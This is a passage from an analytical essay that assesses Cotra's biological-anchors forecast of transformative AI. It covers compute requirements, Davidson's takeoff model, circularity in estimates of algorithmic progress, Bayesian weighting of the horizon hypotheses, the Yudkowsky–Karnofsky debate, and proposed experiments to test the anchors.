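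A forecast date can also be wrong even if the compute bands are right. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so a requirement of 10^34 FLOP was eleven orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as Cotra's numbers imply, reaching 10^34 FLOP takes about twenty years. At the 10.7-fold growth in John Crox's 2025 review, it takes less than eleven, which brings the date forward from 2040 to 2031 without changing the requirement. Cotra's actual median was later than 2040 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

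Astral Codex Ten reports that Crox put the corrected growth figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 model and got a date of 2030. That model uses the same approach as Cotra's and adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. But this account leaves out half of the correction, because *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, which appears to be Crox's review, also lowers the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

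| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Requirement cut from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The date of about 2030 is the average over several scenarios, and the most conservative one gives 2035. Faster growth alone does not bring the date forward to about 2030.

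The lower requirement comes from the capabilities of existing models. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* estimates that training the best models of late 2024, such as o1, took the equivalent of about 10^27 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. It assumes that these models could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson estimates that going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. About 5.3 of those remain after 2.5%, which puts the requirement for full automation at 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

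This method infers a requirement from capability at a given compute, and it works only because Davidson's model describes how automation rises with compute. Cotra's hypotheses include no such curve. The result also depends heavily on two guesses. If the 2024 models could automate only 1% of research tasks and the full rise in automation takes eight orders of magnitude of compute, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, 500 times higher.

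Even the lower requirement falls well within Cotra's range. If algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, the requirement would be about 2 × 10^33 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is slightly below the genome median and less than a tenth of the medium-horizon median. Davidson's original figure was higher than the 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP at the centre of Cotra's estimate, so the cut corrects his number more than hers. The late date therefore does not show that her bands were wrong.

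An accurate date would not have been strong evidence for any of the hypotheses either, because the date changes little with how they are weighted. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten changed several of Cotra's inputs, including these weights, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of the changes had opposing effects. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 article, the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, so a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date by itself.

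A bad forecasting method can still produce a plausible date. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) recounts that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted in about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Their method ignored the cost of training, which was a mistake even if AGI does arrive in 2029.

A better criticism of Cotra's forecast is that it was too confident about growth. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, noted that she used single numbers instead of ranges for the rates for hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. This is partly why her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those in the middle of current forecasts.

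### Circular measurements

Most estimates of algorithmic progress are based on model performance. If researchers use them to convert compute to 2020 terms and then measure capability at each level of compute, the test is partly circular, because performance scores were already used in the conversion.

For example, working back from GPT-5's benchmark scores gave a 2020-equivalent compute of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. If its capability score had been 0.2 higher, the same method would have given a figure 3.3 times larger. No score could have made GPT-5 look too capable for its 2020-equivalent compute, because the method assumes a fixed relationship between capability and 2020-equivalent compute. A surprisingly good model therefore always counts as faster algorithmic progress and cannot show that the compute requirement is lower than expected.

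Applying one annual rate to every model allows more surprising results, such as the much higher figure for Grok 4 than for GPT-5. But the obvious explanation for that gap was that xAI trained its model less efficiently, which again is not evidence about the requirement.

Agreement between estimates of the rate doesn't solve this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between threefold and fourfold a year. One is Dario Amodei's guess, and the other two are based on efficiency inferred from performance.

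Researchers can reduce the circularity by measuring algorithmic progress on one kind of task and capability on another. For example, they could estimate algorithmic gains from how well models predict text, then see how METR's task time horizons rise with the converted compute. This adds the assumption that a method that saves compute in predicting text saves as much in learning to do long tasks.

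### How strong would the evidence have to be?

Suppose, despite these problems, that someone wants to use recent capabilities to raise the short horizon's weight from 16.5%, its value after the update for the absence of transformative AI, to 50%. Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence required:

**new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence under the short horizon ÷ chance under the alternatives)**

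The prior odds on the short horizon are 16.5 to 83.5, or about 1 to 5. To raise its weight to 50%, evidence would have to be about five times as likely under the short horizon as under the alternatives combined. Evidence twice as likely would raise the weight to 28%, and evidence ten times as likely would raise it to 66%.

A likelihood ratio of five is hard to justify from programming ability. If the chance that models could do day-long software tasks by late 2026 was 80% under the short-horizon hypothesis, it would have to be only 16% under the alternatives taken together. That seems too low, because Cotra expected good programming models whichever hypothesis was right. If the chance under the alternatives was 40%, the ratio is two. These percentages are only illustrative, but anyone who thinks the evidence is decisive has to defend a figure as low as 16% for the alternatives.

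Ruling out the long horizon and evolution, the hypotheses that require the most compute, would raise the short horizon's weight only to 23%, because the medium horizon would gain weight too. Ruling out the medium horizon as well would raise it to 41%. The main difficulty is therefore distinguishing the short horizon from the medium one, and good performance on tasks of a few hours is not enough to do that.

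Several weaker pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Two pieces, each a little more than twice as likely under the short-horizon hypothesis, would be enough. But METR's time horizons, benchmark scores and companies' reports of their own AI use mostly describe the same few models, so multiplying their likelihood ratios would overstate the combined evidence.

### Does the method carry any information?

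Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, would say that no evidence of this kind can justify the anchors. In a December 2021 essay, he argued that the brain's computing power gives no information about how much compute AI will need. Astral Codex Ten quotes the essay at length.

Yudkowsky gave the example of Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. It did not, even though Moravec forecast computer speeds almost exactly and his figure for the brain, 10^13 FLOP per second, is within Carlsmith's range. Cotra could answer that Moravec had left out the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the more basic problem was that Moravec did not know how an AI would turn computation into intelligence, and that nobody knew this in 2020 either.

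Yudkowsky wrote that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people can see that brains and chips use energy differently. People know much less about how each uses computation, and he argued that this ignorance is no reason to expect both to need the same amount: "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He expected developers to reach AGI by some route that Cotra's formula does not describe, probably sooner than she forecast.

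According to Astral Codex Ten, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, responded to the comparison with watts by saying he would take an energy-based forecast seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, reached insect-like abilities at insect-like power levels, and had no better measure available. Computation roughly meets those conditions. This is a good reply to the claim that compute is an arbitrary quantity, since adding training compute has improved models over many orders of magnitude. It is a less convincing defence of the particular compute totals, because compute could matter a great deal even if the brain is the wrong target.

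Karnofsky's broader defence, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that Cotra's method limits the plausible dates for transformative AI without identifying the most likely one. He agreed that developers almost certainly would not build it by the brute-force training she describes. But on her projections, they could afford some of the largest training runs anyone had imagined needing by 2060, and would have had forty years to find a cheaper method. He put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100.

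Reading the anchors as upper limits makes them more defensible but harder to test. If each total is an amount of compute that should be enough, success with less compute does not contradict it. Only failure with that much compute would, and for most of the hypotheses no developer can yet afford the attempt. Karnofsky drew one conclusion that could look wrong fairly soon. He had little sympathy for putting the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, though he could understand 40% to 50%.

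Scott Alexander defended the method again in Astral Codex Ten in February 2026. He argued that Cotra had bet that AI would improve smoothly as effective compute grew, and that it mostly had. The only two sharp changes he identified in the trends were a jump in the growth of training runs around 2010, which Cotra already knew about, and the arrival of reasoning models around 2024. He did not think reasoning models were the kind of new paradigm that Yudkowsky had predicted. He also acknowledged that the anchors' approximate success might have been luck.

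Critics replied that reasoning models were what Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let OpenAI make large gains without the usual hundredfold increase in compute between generations. They also objected to averaging the anchors. If a rough estimate has five steps, each off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically off by a factor of four or five, but only if every step is roughly right. Averaging does not help when the reasoning behind an anchor has no connection to how AI works, which the critics thought was true of counting the computation of ancient worms.

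The critics are right about averaging, but the evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Training for reasoning changed how much capability developers got from a given amount of compute, but it built on large pretrained networks rather than replacing them. Yudkowsky had also suspected that a GPT-style network scaled to the size of a brain would level off at roughly the ability he expected of GPT-4. Larger-scale pretraining still brought gains at GPT-4.5, though nobody has trained a network anywhere near the size of a brain.

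Yudkowsky's expectation of earlier dates looks better so far than Cotra's forecast. But he gave no compute requirement and deliberately avoided naming probabilities for particular years, so his view can't be tested against the record the way hers can, at least in principle.

### Better tests

One of Yudkowsky's objections could be tested by experiment. He estimated that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implied that AI methods had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021. If so, researchers should be able to reproduce the best results of 2021 with 2006 methods and 50 times as much compute. Yudkowsky thought this was obviously impossible.

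Computer chess offers a small version of this test. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, with a modern engine. According to Astral Codex Ten, modern software would have let a team win in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. But the old software could hardly reach the 2015 standard on any amount of hardware. So the apparent gain from better algorithms depends on whether the target is old or new performance.

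Mark Xu, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested as a reason that each method improves with compute over a certain range and then gains little from more. New methods may help mainly by extending that range. If 2020 methods level off somewhere below 10^31 FLOP, no amount of compute would meet the requirement "with 2020 algorithms", and the bands above that point do not describe anything a developer could do.

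Researchers could test this by training a series of models with 2020 designs, data and training recipes at much larger scales than anyone used then. At Grok 4's price per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost around $10 million. If efficiency improved threefold a year over five years, the model should match a 2025 model trained on about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it should match one trained on about 10^21 FLOP. These predictions differ by a factor of 32, so even fairly noisy scores would be enough to tell them apart. Several such runs would also show whether the old methods were levelling off.

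Researchers have tried this only in part. Gundlach's team trained models with older designs, and Patel and Han trained models with older recipes and data, but both used models far smaller than GPT-3. The small scale matters because some methods help mainly in large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives DeepSeek-V3 as an example. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 31 million on faster chips for Llama 3.1 405B, and its most valuable new methods work best at scale.

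Another test is to write down, before training a model, what it will be able to do. DeepMind came close to this when it trained Chinchilla to check a prediction from smaller runs. Developers can predict loss fairly well this way, but predicting which jobs a model will be able to do is harder. For example, within weeks of making her January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizons, Cotra thought it was much too conservative. That forecast was also tied to a date instead of an amount of compute. To test the hypotheses, a prediction would have to specify a training run and differ between the short and medium horizons.

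The most direct test would vary the training horizon. Researchers could give copies of one pretrained model the same total amount of reinforcement learning in the same subject, but reward one copy after ten minutes of work, another after an hour and a third after ten hours. They would then test all the copies on unfamiliar tasks that take days.

The ten-minute copy should do nearly as well as the others if most skill at long work comes from short training, but it should fall behind as the test tasks get longer if long tasks need long training. The ten-hour copy would receive only a sixtieth as many rewards as the ten-minute copy, the reduction that Cotra's formula implies for a horizon sixty times as long. The experiment would therefore also show whether longer feedback makes up for having fewer rewards.

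Existing evidence gives only a rough idea of the result. OpenAI's Dota 2 program won games much longer than its training horizon, but it did not need good long-range strategy to do so. GPT-4o and o3 differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of task length. Developers may know more than they have published, because they have to choose task lengths whenever they plan reinforcement learning. A clean result would be easiest to get for programming, where a computer can check the work. But the long-horizon hypothesis depends on horizons of months, and repeating the experiment with rewards that take that long to arrive would be slow and expensive.
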